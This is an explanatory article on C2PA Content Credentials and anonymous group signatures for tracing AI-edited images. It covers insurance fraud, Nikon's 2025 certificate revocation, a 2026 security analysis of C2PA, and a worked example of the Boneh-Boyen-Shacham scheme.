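# Anonymous device signatures on AI-generated media and the tracing of misuse

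## What a device signature reveals and what investigators want from it

A device signature is a piece of data that a phone, camera or app attaches to an image, video or recording when it creates the file. Anyone who checks the signature can learn what kind of device or app produced the file and whether the file has changed since. Phone makers, camera makers and AI companies have adopted device signatures to help people tell photographs from AI-generated pictures, and Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, dates the first major deployments to 2025. A signature can also reveal who is using the device, so some designers have built signatures that hide which device signed. Whether investigators can still trace a fraudulent or misleading image then depends on who can identify the device despite this protection, and how precisely.

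Suppose a driver photographs a small dent in a car door and uses the phone's AI editing tool to make the door look crushed. The phone signs the picture and marks it as AI-edited, and the driver sends it to an insurer with a claim for a new door.

Some of this misuse is ordinary insurance fraud. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's note, shows a photo of minor car damage beside a copy in which AI has made the damage look worse. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports a growing number of claims with AI-generated pictures of damage and accident scenes, particularly in motor insurance. It gives no count of them. Its headline figure for 2025, more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million, covers claims fraud of every kind. Insurers in Australia concede that their defences have not kept pace, according to Insurance Business'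 *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026).

### Signatures, certificates and Content Credentials

A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the device keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a file, the device computes a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and combines it with the private key. A verifier, meaning anyone who checks a signature, then runs a calculation with the public key that succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature was made with the matching private key.

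A public key is a long number that doesn't identify its holder on its own. In a certificate, an issuer, often the device's manufacturer, signs a statement that the key belongs to a particular company, product or device. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* lists the details an applicant may supply, including an organisation's name, city, country and e-mail address, and explains that the issuer vets them before signing.

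An issuer also needs reason to believe that the key is in a real phone and not on a forger's laptop. Attestation provides this through a cryptographic message that the issuer can check before it certifies the key. C2PA (2024) describes attestation as a security feature by which software proves its own identity and the security characteristics of the device it runs on.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry body behind the main standard for signed media. Its signed records, called Content Credentials, list how a file was made and what various tools did to it. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. Each record has three parts, according to a white paper (C2PA, 2025). Assertions are single statements, such as "created" or "edited". The claim gathers the assertions together, and the claim signature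 seals the claim. One compulsory assertion holds a hash of the picture, so moving the record to another picture breaks the match. Another lists what happened to the file. If AI did some of the work, a field called digitalSourceType marks it, according to C2PA's plain-language explainer.

In the opening example of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a phone or camera stores a thumbnail of the photograph in the record, along with the hashes and some information about the camera. An editing tool that later opens the photo can carry the old record over into the new one. So if the phone signed the original photo of the dented car as well as the edit, the insurer's copy might still contain a small picture of the door with only a dent.

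C2PA maintains a trust list of certificate authorities, the issuers whose certificates a checking program should accept. The program grades each record as well-formed, valid or trusted. A record is well-formed if the program can read it. It is valid if the signature matches and the certificate was in date and had not been revoked, meaning the issuer had not declared that it should no longer be trusted. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list. A time-stamp from a separate authority lets the signature pass even after the certificate expires. C2PA also runs a conformance programme for products, and each certificate records how strong the signing product's security is. These checks do not establish whether a picture is truthful, and a photograph of a staged accident would pass all of them.

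Since version 2.0 of the core standard, the signer has been a tool or device rather than a person, as C2PA explains in its security considerations. A photographer who wants credit can add a separate, optional statement of identity, which the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) specifies in *Identity Assertion*. The driver in the example would be unlikely to add one.

### When the phone signs, when a service signs, and when nothing does

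In the insurance example, the phone produces the signature, so it comes from one device among millions. How much the signature reveals about that device depends on the design of the signature scheme.

If the driver had used an AI image service on the web instead, the service would have signed the image with its own key, which identifies the company and is the same for every customer. Investigators could then identify the driver only through the company's logs.

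Many images carry no signature. The standard is opt-in, so the maker of an editing tool can ignore it. Records can also be lost. C2PA's white paper concedes that platforms that do not support Content Credentials, including social media sites, may routinely remove or corrupt them, and its security document offers no protection against complete removal. An invisible watermark or a match on the picture's content can lead back to a stored copy of the record, but only if somebody stored one. Debevoise lists requesting the native file among the checks open to an insurer, and a Content Credential is most likely to survive in that file. When no record can be recovered, critics should not blame the anonymity of the signature, since a fully identifying signature would have failed too.

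In the cases so far, the label correctly records that AI edited the picture. But a synthetic image can also carry a valid signature and a label that presents it as a camera photograph. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a "reversal" attack, which makes synthetic media look authentic or authentic media look synthetic. C2PA's security document also lists the risk that an attacker gets a camera to sign a fake. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras and recorders cannot support high-confidence results, and that makers need to build in secure enclaves, which are walled-off areas of the hardware that protect keys and signing.

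A false camera signature on an AI-edited photo is worse for an insurer than no signature, because it allays the suspicion of the crushed door that an "AI-edited" label would raise. The investigator also has a more urgent task than identifying the user, which is to find the compromised device or stolen key and every other picture it has signed, so that the issuer can revoke the certificate.

### Three questions and three observers

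Tracing covers any step from an image towards its source, and people who argue about it often have different steps in mind. An investigator may ask:

- Do these images share a source?
- Which device made them?
- Who was using it?

Linking means determining whether several images came from the same device, and it does not require anyone's name. It may well be what an insurer wants most. The insurer already knows who sent the claim, but not whether the same phone produced the images of damage in six other claims under six other names. Aviva describes "professional enablers" who attach themselves to claims and inflate the costs, and a shared phone would be good evidence of one. A disinformation investigator with fifty pictures from fifty accounts faces a similar question, except that the account names may all be false.

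Identifying the device is a further step, useful when police have seized a phone and want to know whether it made the picture. Identifying the user is harder still, because families share phones and thieves sell stolen ones. Debevoise warns insurers about "proof risk", the burden of showing intentional and material deception rather than a mistake or an aggressive estimate. A signature can show that a phone's AI tool altered the door, but not who held the phone or what that person intended.

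The answers also depend on who is asking. The public has only the file, while the issuer also has its records of the certificates it granted. A court can compel the issuer to hand over those records, but not records the issuer never made. Some designs also give a chosen authority a special key for identifying signers, and a court can compel that authority too. The table assumes the simplest design, in which a device signs everything with one certificate.

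| | The public | The issuer | A court that can compel the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these images share a source? | Yes, the same certificate appears in each | Yes | Yes |
| Which device made them? | Only if the certificate names it | Yes, if it recorded which device got the certificate | Yes, if the issuer kept that record |
| Who was using it? | Not from the signature | Perhaps, from sales or account records | Perhaps, from those records and other evidence |

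### Unlinkability and the anonymity set

Two signatures are unlinkable to an observer who cannot tell whether the same signer made both. Calling a signature "unlinkable" means very little without specifying the observer.

Paquin, who works on cryptography at Microsoft, shows that signatures remain linkable after the owner's name is removed from a certificate, because the same certificate appears in every file. If the device uses a new certificate for each picture, verifiers can no longer link the pictures, but the issuer still can because it recognises every certificate it granted. Paquin therefore calls X.509, the certificate format that C2PA uses, "inescapably linkable". Hiding the signer from the issuer as well requires different cryptography, or a further step after signing that conceals the certificate.

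Unlinkability concerns pairs of signatures. For a single signature, the useful measure is the anonymity set, which is all the signers who could have made it, as far as a given observer can tell. Suppose 10,000,000 phones share one kind of signature, so the signature alone could have come from any of them. The file shows the phone's model, and one phone in four is that model, which leaves 2,500,000. The file also gives a time and a town, and one in 50,000 of the remaining phones was in that town at that time, which leaves 50.

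10,000,000 × 1/4 × 1/50,000 = 50

Ordinary details about the picture reduced the set from ten million to fifty without any failure in the cryptography. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review by the World Privacy Forum, an American research group, points out that the records can include the precise location where someone made a file. C2PA allows tools to omit such details and lets editors redact some of them later. The size of the set also depends on the observer. Most people cannot find out which phones were in the town, but a court might get the answer from a phone network. For an issuer that recognises the certificate, the set contains only one device from the start.

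Police can manage a list of fifty phones, but being on it is weak evidence against any one owner. If the driver lives in the town, the match on place is unsurprising. That leaves only the match on model, which one phone in four would share.

A certificate with no name on it can still be dangerous to its holder if an investigator can link the pictures signed with it. Suppose the first picture leaves a list of about fifty phones, and a second picture comes from another town on another day, again a place and time that only one phone in 50,000 would fit. If the investigator can link the two pictures, the same phone made both, and the expected number of the other 49 phones that also fit the second picture is 49 × 1/50,000, or about 0.001. The list has in effect shrunk to a single phone, although neither signature named it. This calculation assumes that phones move about independently, which is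 false of a couple on holiday together. If the investigator can't link the pictures, there are two lists of about fifty phones and no proof that the same phone made both pictures.

### Why some people need anonymity and others need tracing

Paquin's first example is a photographer who documents human rights abuses under a hostile government. The photographer wants to show membership of a news agency's network without giving a name. The agency does not want to be able to work out the name either, because a government could then force the agency to reveal it. In another example, a newspaper wants to publish a confidential source's video with its proof of authenticity but without a device identifier. In a third, a whistleblower signs recordings with a corporate identity and has to fear the employer, which issued that identity. Finally, an artist who works under a pseudonym wants pictures that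 can be linked to each other but not to a legal name.

People in danger can protect themselves by leaving the signature off, but their evidence may then be less credible when they most need to be believed. C2PA's explainer describes a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest, and whose footage has a better chance in court because its credential can be verified. World Privacy Forum adds that the absence of a credential can itself count against a file. Redaction helps, but World Privacy Forum notes that some details cannot be removed and that others may remain accessible after removal. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms, which World Privacy Forum cites, that use of the tools may result in human rights violations and that states may abuse the system.

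Supporters of tracing can also point to victims. Other policyholders pay for a false claim about a crushed door through their premiums, and if an insurer can only treat each false claim separately, a ring that files forty of them looks like forty unrelated drivers. Debevoise notes that insurers consider a referral to the police or a fraud bureau when clearly fraudulent claims repeat, especially if there are signs of organised crime. Linking claims by device signature would reveal that repetition. Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider giving forensic investigators access to weaker provenance signals that are unfit for public display, and they list fraud prevention among the uses of the technology.

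Tracing can also clear people. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, reports that Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at a British claims firm, is concerned that genuine footage is being dismissed as AI-generated. Debevoise cautions insurers against wrongly denying legitimate claims. Evidence that a picture of a crushed door came from the claimant's own phone on the day of the crash could help an honest claimant. Tracing can also protect other owners of the same device. If one camera signs a fake, an issuer that can find that camera's certificate can revoke it alone, rather than possibly having to withdraw trust from every camera of that model.

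## Nikon's withdrawal of its camera certificates in 2025

In August 2025 Nikon began letting owners of one of its cameras sign their photographs. Within a month it told them that every certificate it had issued would become invalid, whether or not the owner had done anything wrong. The cameras used ordinary certificates with no special protection for anonymity, so their signatures were among the easiest device signatures to trace, which makes the case a useful baseline for the anonymous designs.

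### From launch to suspension

Nikon (2024) announced that it was developing the function for the Z6III, a mirrorless camera, and planned to release it to some news agencies in mid-2025. Nikon released it on 27 August 2025 in version 2.00 of the camera's firmware, its built-in software. Nikon (2025) called it the Nikon Authenticity Service, aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators, and said it let users prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera.

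Eight days later, on 4 September, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that in at least one situation the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw. Nikon confirmed a problem the same day and suspended the service on 5 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack's first demonstration used a photo from a second Z6III that had no certificate. Over the next few weeks he also got his certified camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

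The camera used its own key to put a genuine signature on a picture that should not have had one. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone stole a key.

About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon e-mailed everyone who had registered. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the message. Nikon said it would invalidate all certificates issued and loaded onto cameras between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials already attached to photographs "cannot be used as proof of provenance". The company promised to announce when the service would resume.

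Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted on 25 August that the service was still off a year later. Nikon released the next Z6III firmware, version 2.01, in October. The changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) cover lens support, menu names and an overexposure fault, but not the authenticity function.

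### What a Nikon certificate revealed

Each camera had its own certificate. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, explains that the owner applied through Nikon's cloud service, connected the camera and imported a certificate issued by an outside vendor. An owner could get a new certificate up to ten times, and each new one revoked the previous one. This rule wouldn't make sense for a shared certificate, because one owner's replacement would have cut off everyone else.

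According to the manual, the signed record could include the camera, the date and time, and the photographer. Anyone could also link pictures from the same camera because they shared a certificate. The vendor presumably knew which certificate it had supplied, and Nikon had the account of the person who applied for it. A court would probably have needed records from both companies to trace a picture to a customer. This system would have been unsuitable for Paquin's photographer under a hostile government.

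Because of the flaw, a certificate still identified the camera that had signed a picture, but the picture itself might have come from another camera or from an AI program. The certificate is still a good lead for a fraud investigator, because somebody with access to the signing camera must have been involved. It stays in the file after revocation, so an investigator can compare it with others even when checking programs no longer accept it.

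### How an issuer revokes a certificate

A signed picture carries a copy of the device's certificate, and the issuer cannot recall those copies. It has to publish the revocation elsewhere and rely on verifiers to check for it. C2PA adopted the older certificate system used for secure websites and signed PDFs (C2PA, 2025), which gives verifiers two ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

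One is a certificate revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of all the certificates an authority has revoked. The checking program downloads the whole list and searches it for the serial number of the picture's certificate. The other is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the program sends the authority a query about a single certificate and receives a status such as "good" or "revoked". An OCSP query is small and the answer is up to date, but the authority learns that someone at a particular internet address is checking a particular certificate, which a newspaper examining a leaked photograph might want to keep private.

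C2PA also lets the signing device or program fetch the certificate's revocation status when it signs and store it in the file, so the verifier doesn't have to request it. This protects the verifier's privacy, but the stored status doesn't reflect later revocations. A status of "good" fetched on 30 August 2025 would still be in a Nikon file today.

After Nikon revoked its certificates, cameras that had not reconnected to its cloud kept theirs and could still sign, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, although C2PA's software kit contained the code to do it. Horshack's fakes passed unless he forced the check. heise online's *Photo news* also reports that other checking sites continued to accept the false images. Horshack, who thought Nikon had done everything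 it could, asked the developers of one widely available tool to run the check by default.

### What a time-stamp can save

Revoking a device's certificate need not invalidate every picture the device has signed. A time-stamp authority, which is independent of the camera, can take a hash of a signature, add the current time and sign the two together, which proves that the signature existed at that time. C2PA says that an issuer can therefore revoke only some of a device's signatures, based on their time-stamps, and that a record can remain valid even if the issuer later revokes its certificate.

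Suppose a thief steals a photographer's camera on 1 June and uses it to sign fakes. The issuer revokes the certificate from that date. A picture with a trusted time-stamp from May stays valid, and one stamped on 2 June fails. A May picture with no trusted time-stamp also fails, because its date depends on the camera's clock, which the thief could have changed.

The firmware that introduced signing also contained the flaw, so Nikon had no date before which signatures were safe. A photojournalist who took an honest picture on 30 August and had it time-stamped that evening could show when it was signed, but a fake could have had a genuine time-stamp from the same evening.

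It helped that Horshack found the flaw so early. If he had found it after three years, the same reasoning would have cast doubt on three years of news photographs, whether or not they were time-stamped.

### The April 2026 analysis of C2PA

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the Nikon case as evidence in a broader criticism of the C2PA standard. The paper analyses the specification, several checking tools and the programme that certifies products. Nine of its eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) and one at the US National Security Agency. The other, Neal Krawetz, develops photo-forensics software and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021.

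Their main method was a formal analysis of the core protocols, which they describe as the first for C2PA. In such an analysis, researchers write out a protocol as an exact exchange of messages, then use software to find the essentially different ways the exchange could run while an attacker intercepts and alters the messages. If two honest parties can finish with different values for the same item, the protocol does not guarantee agreement on it.

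The signing device and the checking program agree on the assertions but may not agree on the trusted time-stamp. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so somebody can replace it without the checking program detecting the change.

An honest authority stamps only the present moment, so a replacement timestamp should be later than the original. In the example of the stolen camera, a later date would not help the thief pass off a June fake as a May photograph, but it could make a genuine May photograph look as if the thief had signed it. UMBC's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a notice for a talk on the work, similarly describes the danger as a way for an adversary to cast doubt on a record.

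Golaszewski and colleagues were more worried about revocation. A revoked certificate is supposed to make a record invalid, but they say the specification leaves the check optional out of concern for privacy. A program that does check may use only OCSP, because C2PA forbids revocation lists. They think C2PA has the privacy argument backwards, because downloading a whole list does not reveal to the authority which picture is being checked, whereas an OCSP query identifies a single certificate.

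The researchers used Horshack's AI image as their example. Adobe's Inspect tool rated its signature valid and another tool, Verifieddit, rated it invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025 and the test to more than six months later, which would put the test after a summary published on 23 April 2026. PetaPixel reported in September 2025 that forced checks already failed, so the revocation more likely happened that month. The tools' disagreement is a problem whichever date is correct.

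The revocation finding also explains why the researchers came to judge C2PA more harshly. In the February UMBC notice, they still said that C2PA met its limited goal of making changes to the assertions detectable. By April they had concluded that it achieved none of its security goals, because an attacker with a compromised key can write any assertions, and a program that skips the revocation check will accept them. The formal analysis did not show that someone without a key could alter the assertions unnoticed. A reader who expects checking tools to start looking for revoked certificates could reasonably judge C2PA less harshly than the researchers did in their April summary.

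Some authentic files failed verification even though no certificate had been revoked. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A trusted time-stamp is supposed to prevent this, but C2PA makes time-stamps optional. The standard also lets a signer leave some data unprotected by the signature. The researchers changed the recorded location in one signed phone photo, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. Such a change could mislead an insurer who relies on a photo for the location of a crash.

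Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but say people should not yet rely on it for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. They recommend mandatory revocation checks that protect privacy, timestamps firmly tied to the content, and independent security audits. Their caution is right for pictures from the Z6III, since a "valid" result from a tool that skipped the revocation check is worth little.

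C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. It adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and Google adopted some in its Pixel 10 Pro phone. The researchers say that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

Compulsory checks would reduce privacy if tools made them through OCSP. Existing tools already reveal a good deal about their users. McCollum, a doctoral researcher who compared the study with work on human rights, highlights one of its findings in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (2026). Even a tool that checks files on the user's own computer contacted a server every minute, which exposed when an investigator was examining a file and for how long.

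### Why Nikon revoked every certificate

Nikon did not explain in its e-mail why it revoked so widely. Horshack, quoted by Nikon Rumors, had given a reason beforehand: without revocation, pictures already signed through the flaw would still pass checks after Nikon repaired the firmware.

With one certificate per camera, Nikon could have revoked Horshack's alone. But every other camera in the service had the same flaw, and Horshack had made it public. If three of 1,000 certificate holders had signed fakes, Nikon could have looked up all 1,000 in its records and still not known which three certificates to revoke. It had no complete record of what the cameras had signed, and a fake carried the same kind of signature as a genuine photograph.

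So traceable signatures did not spare the honest owners, and anonymous ones would hardly have changed Nikon's decision. Singling out a device is more useful when the issuer knows which device is bad, as with the stolen camera. Anonymous designs try to keep that ability. Direct Anonymous Attestation, used in security chips, allows revocation without naming the signer, and Apple can revoke by individual sensor. With either kind of signature, somebody first has to find a bad signature or a compromised device, because an issuer that cannot tell bad signatures from good ones has to distrust them all.

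## Group signatures with an authority that can identify the signer

Anyone with two pictures from the same Nikon camera could link them, because both files contained the camera's certificate. With a group signature, only one authority, called the opener, can do this. It holds a secret key that reveals who signed.

Chaum and van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) retells Chaum's example of a company where each department has its own printer. The printer should accept jobs only from the department's staff, without revealing who they are. If somebody misuses the printer, however, the company wants to find out who it was. A shared password would keep the staff anonymous, but the company couldn't identify the culprit. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of privacy-preserving signatures by Chator, Green and Tiwari, similarly distinguishes signing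 with one common key, which makes members anonymous, from a true group signature scheme, in which the manager can also trace each signature to its signer.

### The parties and the procedures

Manulis, Fleischhacker and colleagues (2012), in *Group Signatures*, a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describe how such schemes work. The signers are the members of the group, which could be phones or cameras. In the simplest schemes a single manager admits members and identifies them when necessary. Other schemes divide the work between an issuer, which admits members but cannot identify signers, and an opener, which identifies signers but cannot admit anyone. There are five procedures:

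- **Set up:** the authorities create a public key for the whole group, an issuing key and an opening key.
- **Join:** the issuer admits a device, which ends up with its own secret signing key.
- **Sign:** the device signs a picture with its secret key.
- **Verify:** anyone checks the signature with the group's public key, which is the same for every member.
- **Open:** the opener uses its key to find out which member signed.

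Like a Nikon camera, a group member gets a certificate, but it keeps the certificate secret and only proves that it has one.

### Full anonymity and full traceability

For years cryptographers described the security of these schemes with a growing list of informal, overlapping requirements. In 2003, *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, replaced the list with two precise definitions, each written as a game against an attacker.

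In the game for full anonymity, the attacker knows every member's secret signing key. The attacker chooses a message and two members, one of the two signs the message, and the attacker guesses which. Before guessing, the attacker may ask the opener to open any other signature. The scheme is fully anonymous if no practical attacker can guess noticeably better than chance. Bellare and colleagues conclude that anonymity and unlinkability are technically the same property, so an outsider who cannot identify the signers cannot link their signatures either.

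The attacker in this game has every signing key, so the definition also means that police who extract the key from a seized phone cannot use it to confirm that the phone signed a particular picture. They have to ask the opener or find the picture still stored on the phone.

In the game for full traceability, dishonest members pool their signing keys and also have a stolen copy of the opening key. They win if they produce a valid signature that the opener cannot open, or one that opens to someone who is not one of them. If no practical attacker can win, every valid signature leads to a member whose key helped make it.

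Bellare and colleagues built a scheme that meets both definitions, but they described it as a proof that such schemes can exist, not as a scheme for practical use.

### How the 2004 scheme works

A year later Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), in *Short Group Signatures*, published a scheme that was practical for small devices. One intended use was a safety system in which cars broadcast signed warnings to nearby vehicles, for example when braking hard. Each warning reveals the car's speed and location, so drivers would want to hide which car sent it. The signature also had to fit into 250 bytes.

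The calculations use a set of elements that mathematicians also call a group, unrelated to the group of phones. Every element is a power of a fixed element g, and the exponents wrap round at a prime number p, as hours wrap round at 12. In the real scheme, p has about 170 binary digits, and nobody has a practical way to work out an exponent from an element on an ordinary computer. The examples below use p = 101 and show the exponents.

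The issuer has a secret number γ. To admit a phone, the issuer picks a random number x and computes

A = g^(1/(γ + x))

The phone's signing key is the pair (A, x). Raising A to the power γ + x gives g, and under the scheme's assumptions nobody without γ can make a new pair with this property. If γ = 7 and x = 5, then γ + x = 12. Since 12 × 59 = 708 = 7 × 101 + 1, dividing an exponent by 12 is the same as multiplying it by 59, so A = g^59.

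The opener has two secret numbers, ξ1 and ξ2. The group's public key includes three elements u, v and h for which u^ξ1 = v^ξ2 = h. When the phone signs a picture, it picks two new random numbers, α and β, and encrypts A as three elements:

T1 = u^α

T2 = v^β

T3 = A × h^(α + β)

Suppose the opener's numbers are 3 and 5, with u = g^10, v = g^6 and h = g^30. If the phone picks α = 4 and β = 9, the signature contains g^40, g^54 and g^45. If it picks α = 20 and β = 3 for the next picture, that signature contains g^99, g^18 and g^42. In the real scheme, only the opener could tell that both signatures contain the same A.

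Encrypting A is not enough, because a forger could encrypt any element at all. The phone therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden A belongs to a valid pair. The proof relies on a pairing, a function e that combines two elements and in effect multiplies their exponents. The public key also includes w = g2^γ, where g2 is a counterpart of g in a second set of elements. A pair is valid if

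e(A, w × g2^x) = e(g, g2)

The phone must not reveal A or x, so it proves a rearranged version of this equation that uses T3 in place of A. The proof has five linked parts. In the simplest, the phone shows that it knows the α inside T1:

1. The phone picks a random number r and computes R = u^r.
2. It hashes the picture together with T1, T2, T3, R and four similar values from the other parts of the proof. The result is a number c.
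3. It computes s = r + cα and puts c and s in the signature.
4. The verifier computes u^s / T1^c, which should equal R, then repeats the hash and checks that the result is c.

The random value r keeps α hidden. A phone that does not know α cannot compute a correct s, because it has to fix R before it learns c. If it could give correct answers s and s′ for two different values c and c′ with the same R, it could compute α as (s − s′)/(c − c′). The hash also includes the picture, so if anyone changes a pixel, the verifier gets a different c and rejects the signature.

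To open a signature, the opener first verifies it, then removes the encryption:

A = T3 / (T1^ξ1 × T2^ξ2)

For the first picture in the example, the exponent is 45 − 3 × 40 − 5 × 54 = −345, which becomes 59 after wrapping round at 101. For the second, it is 42 − 3 × 99 − 5 × 18 = −345, the same value. The opener looks up g^59 in the list of members and finds the phone.

The signature is 192 bytes long, compared with 128 for an ordinary RSA signature of similar strength, and its size does not depend on the number of members. Security levels have risen since 2004, and at the 256 bits per component that Chator and colleagues assume in their comparisons, its nine components would take 288 bytes, still negligible next to a photograph.

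Boneh and colleagues proved full traceability, but only a weaker form of anonymity, in which the attacker cannot ask the opener to open other signatures. They considered this reasonable because the authorities would probably tightly control access to opening. Their anonymity proof does not cover cases where an insurer regularly sends signatures to the opener and gets names back. Their upper bound on a forger's chance of success also grows in proportion to group size, so the guarantee is weaker for ten million phones than for a thousand.

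### What the insurer and the opener can learn

Suppose the driver's phone is one of 10,000,000 in a group and signs the picture of the crushed door with this scheme. The insurer can check that one of the phones signed the picture and that the file has not changed since. The insurer cannot tell from the signatures whether the same phone also produced the pictures in six other claims. If the file includes the phone's model, the time or the place, those details can still shrink the anonymity set.

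If the insurer persuades the opener to act, the opener recovers A. To match A to a particular phone, it needs the list of members that the issuer compiled. Chow, Zhang and Zhang point out that many schemes depend on such a list and that the group manager can refuse to supply it. A refusal would block an investigation, but it could also protect a photographer from an opener acting alone. Even without the list, the opener would see the same A in all seven pictures and could report that they came from one phone.

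| | The insurer | The opener without the list | The opener with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these images share a source? | Cannot tell from the signatures | Yes | Yes |
| Which device made them? | One of 10,000,000, before other clues | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Who was using it? | Cannot tell from the signatures | Cannot tell | Perhaps, from sales or account records |

This arrangement works well when the insurer already suspects a few claims, but less well for finding fraud rings that nobody has noticed. To look for shared phones among 10,000 claims, the insurer would have to send the opener all 10,000 signatures, nearly all of them from honest customers. With ordinary certificates, the insurer could run the search itself.

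Whether the opener finds a person's name or only a device depends on how the phone joined the group. Manulis and colleagues describe schemes in which each member joins with a personal key that a certification authority has already tied to an identity, so the opener finds a name. If the manufacturer enrolled the phone in the factory, the opener finds something like a serial number, and investigators then have to trace it through sales and account records. Neither result establishes who was using the phone.

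### Protection against false accusations

In the basic 2004 scheme, the issuer knows every phone's signing key, so a dishonest issuer could produce a fake whose signature opens to an innocent driver's phone. The opener could also lie. Bellare and colleagues describe a dishonest manager who accuses a member at random or falsely claims that a signature cannot be opened. Cryptographers call a false attribution "framing".

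Boneh and colleagues sketched a remedy for the issuer's side of the problem. When a phone joins, it contributes a secret number y, and its key becomes a triple (A, x, y) that satisfies

A^(γ + x) × h1^y = g

where h1 is another public element. The issuer never learns y, so it cannot sign as the phone.

Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi proposed stopping the opener from lying by having it publish a proof along with the signer's name. In their scheme, the opener would release the decrypted contents of the signature and the random numbers the phone used to encrypt them. Anyone could then repeat the encryption and check that the result matches the signature.

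Bellare, Shi and Zhang (2004) made protection against framing a formal requirement in *Foundations of Group Signatures*, a sequel about groups that members join over time. In their model, nobody can produce an acceptable proof that a member signed something they did not, even if the issuer and the opener conspire. A driver accused of faking the crushed door could ask a court to check the opener's proof instead of relying on the opener's word.

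*On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues, 2012) later showed that, in this model, a dishonest member may still be able to claim an honest member's signature by forging a proof of ownership. A fraudster might use such a proof to pass off another driver's genuine crash photograph as their own.

The model also assumes that the authorities can rely on a common record of who joined. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) observe that the issuer and the opener are often separate organisations in practice. In the full paper, *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, they examine what happens when the two share no trusted record. If the issuer is dishonest, an honest opener can still open every valid signature, but the identity it finds may never have joined properly. They also built a scheme that satisfies definitions in the style of the 2004 model but lets a dishonest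 opener make valid signatures that belong to no member. They propose three further requirements to close these gaps. Until a scheme meets them, a court would be wise to ask for the issuer's evidence that a phone joined, as well as the opener's proof that it signed.

### When opening leads to the wrong phone or nowhere

Full traceability guarantees that a signature leads to a member whose key helped to make it, but a thief may have used that key. The definition does not distinguish a member who cheats from one whose key has been stolen. If a fraud ring extracts the key from a stolen phone, the authority will trace every fake the ring signs with it to the phone's owner. Protection against framing does not help, since it covers only members whose keys are still secret.

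If a camera had a flaw like Nikon's, the opener would identify the camera that signed a fake, but not where the picture came from. If the driver had used an editing program that doesn't sign its output, there would be no signature to open.

A stolen issuer's key is more dangerous than a stolen phone key, which misleads investigators about only one phone. Bellare and colleagues warn that anyone with the issuer's key can create dummy members and sign untraceable messages with their keys, so its theft could cast doubt on the signatures of all ten million phones.

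When the authorities know which phone's key has leaked, they can revoke it. In Boneh and colleagues' method, a revocation authority publishes the revoked key. Verifiers use it to calculate a new public key for the group, and the remaining phones use it to update their signing keys, but the revoked phone cannot update its own. The update has to reach all verifiers at the same moment, because anyone who has seen the published key can forge signatures that a verifier with the old public key will accept. If a checking tool ignored revocation, as some did in the Nikon case, anyone who read the revocation list could forge signatures that the tool would accept.

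After the public key changes, an honest phone's earlier signatures still match only the old key, so the scheme needs a rule for old pictures. According to Bellare and colleagues, a scheme can accept a signature if the signer was a member at the time of signing, or only if the signer is still a member at the time of checking. News photographs would need the first rule, and verifiers would then need a reliable date for each picture, which a trusted time-stamp provides.

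Boneh and colleagues also mention an alternative, verifier-local revocation, in which phones keep their keys and verifiers check each signature against a list. The list contains only a fragment of each revoked key, so nobody can use it to sign. But a verifier that can recognise a revoked phone's signatures can also link them to each other, even if the phone was revoked because it was stolen from its owner.

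### The opener can open everything

In the basic scheme, the opener can open any signature. The phone encrypts A the same way whether the picture shows a faked car door or police violence at a protest. The opener needs only a copy of the signature, which anyone can get from a published photograph.

Opening a signature also leaves no public trace. The opener does a short calculation in private, which changes neither the signature nor the group's public key. Even if the scheme requires a proof, the opener has to produce it only to convince someone else, and can identify the signer without telling anyone. Honest members therefore cannot know how many signatures it has opened.

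An independent opener that acts only on a court order might be a fair compromise for an insurer. It would not suit Paquin's photographer under a hostile government, because an opener can identify the signer, an ability the news agency in that example wants to avoid. Moving the key to another organisation helps only if the government cannot pressure that organisation too.

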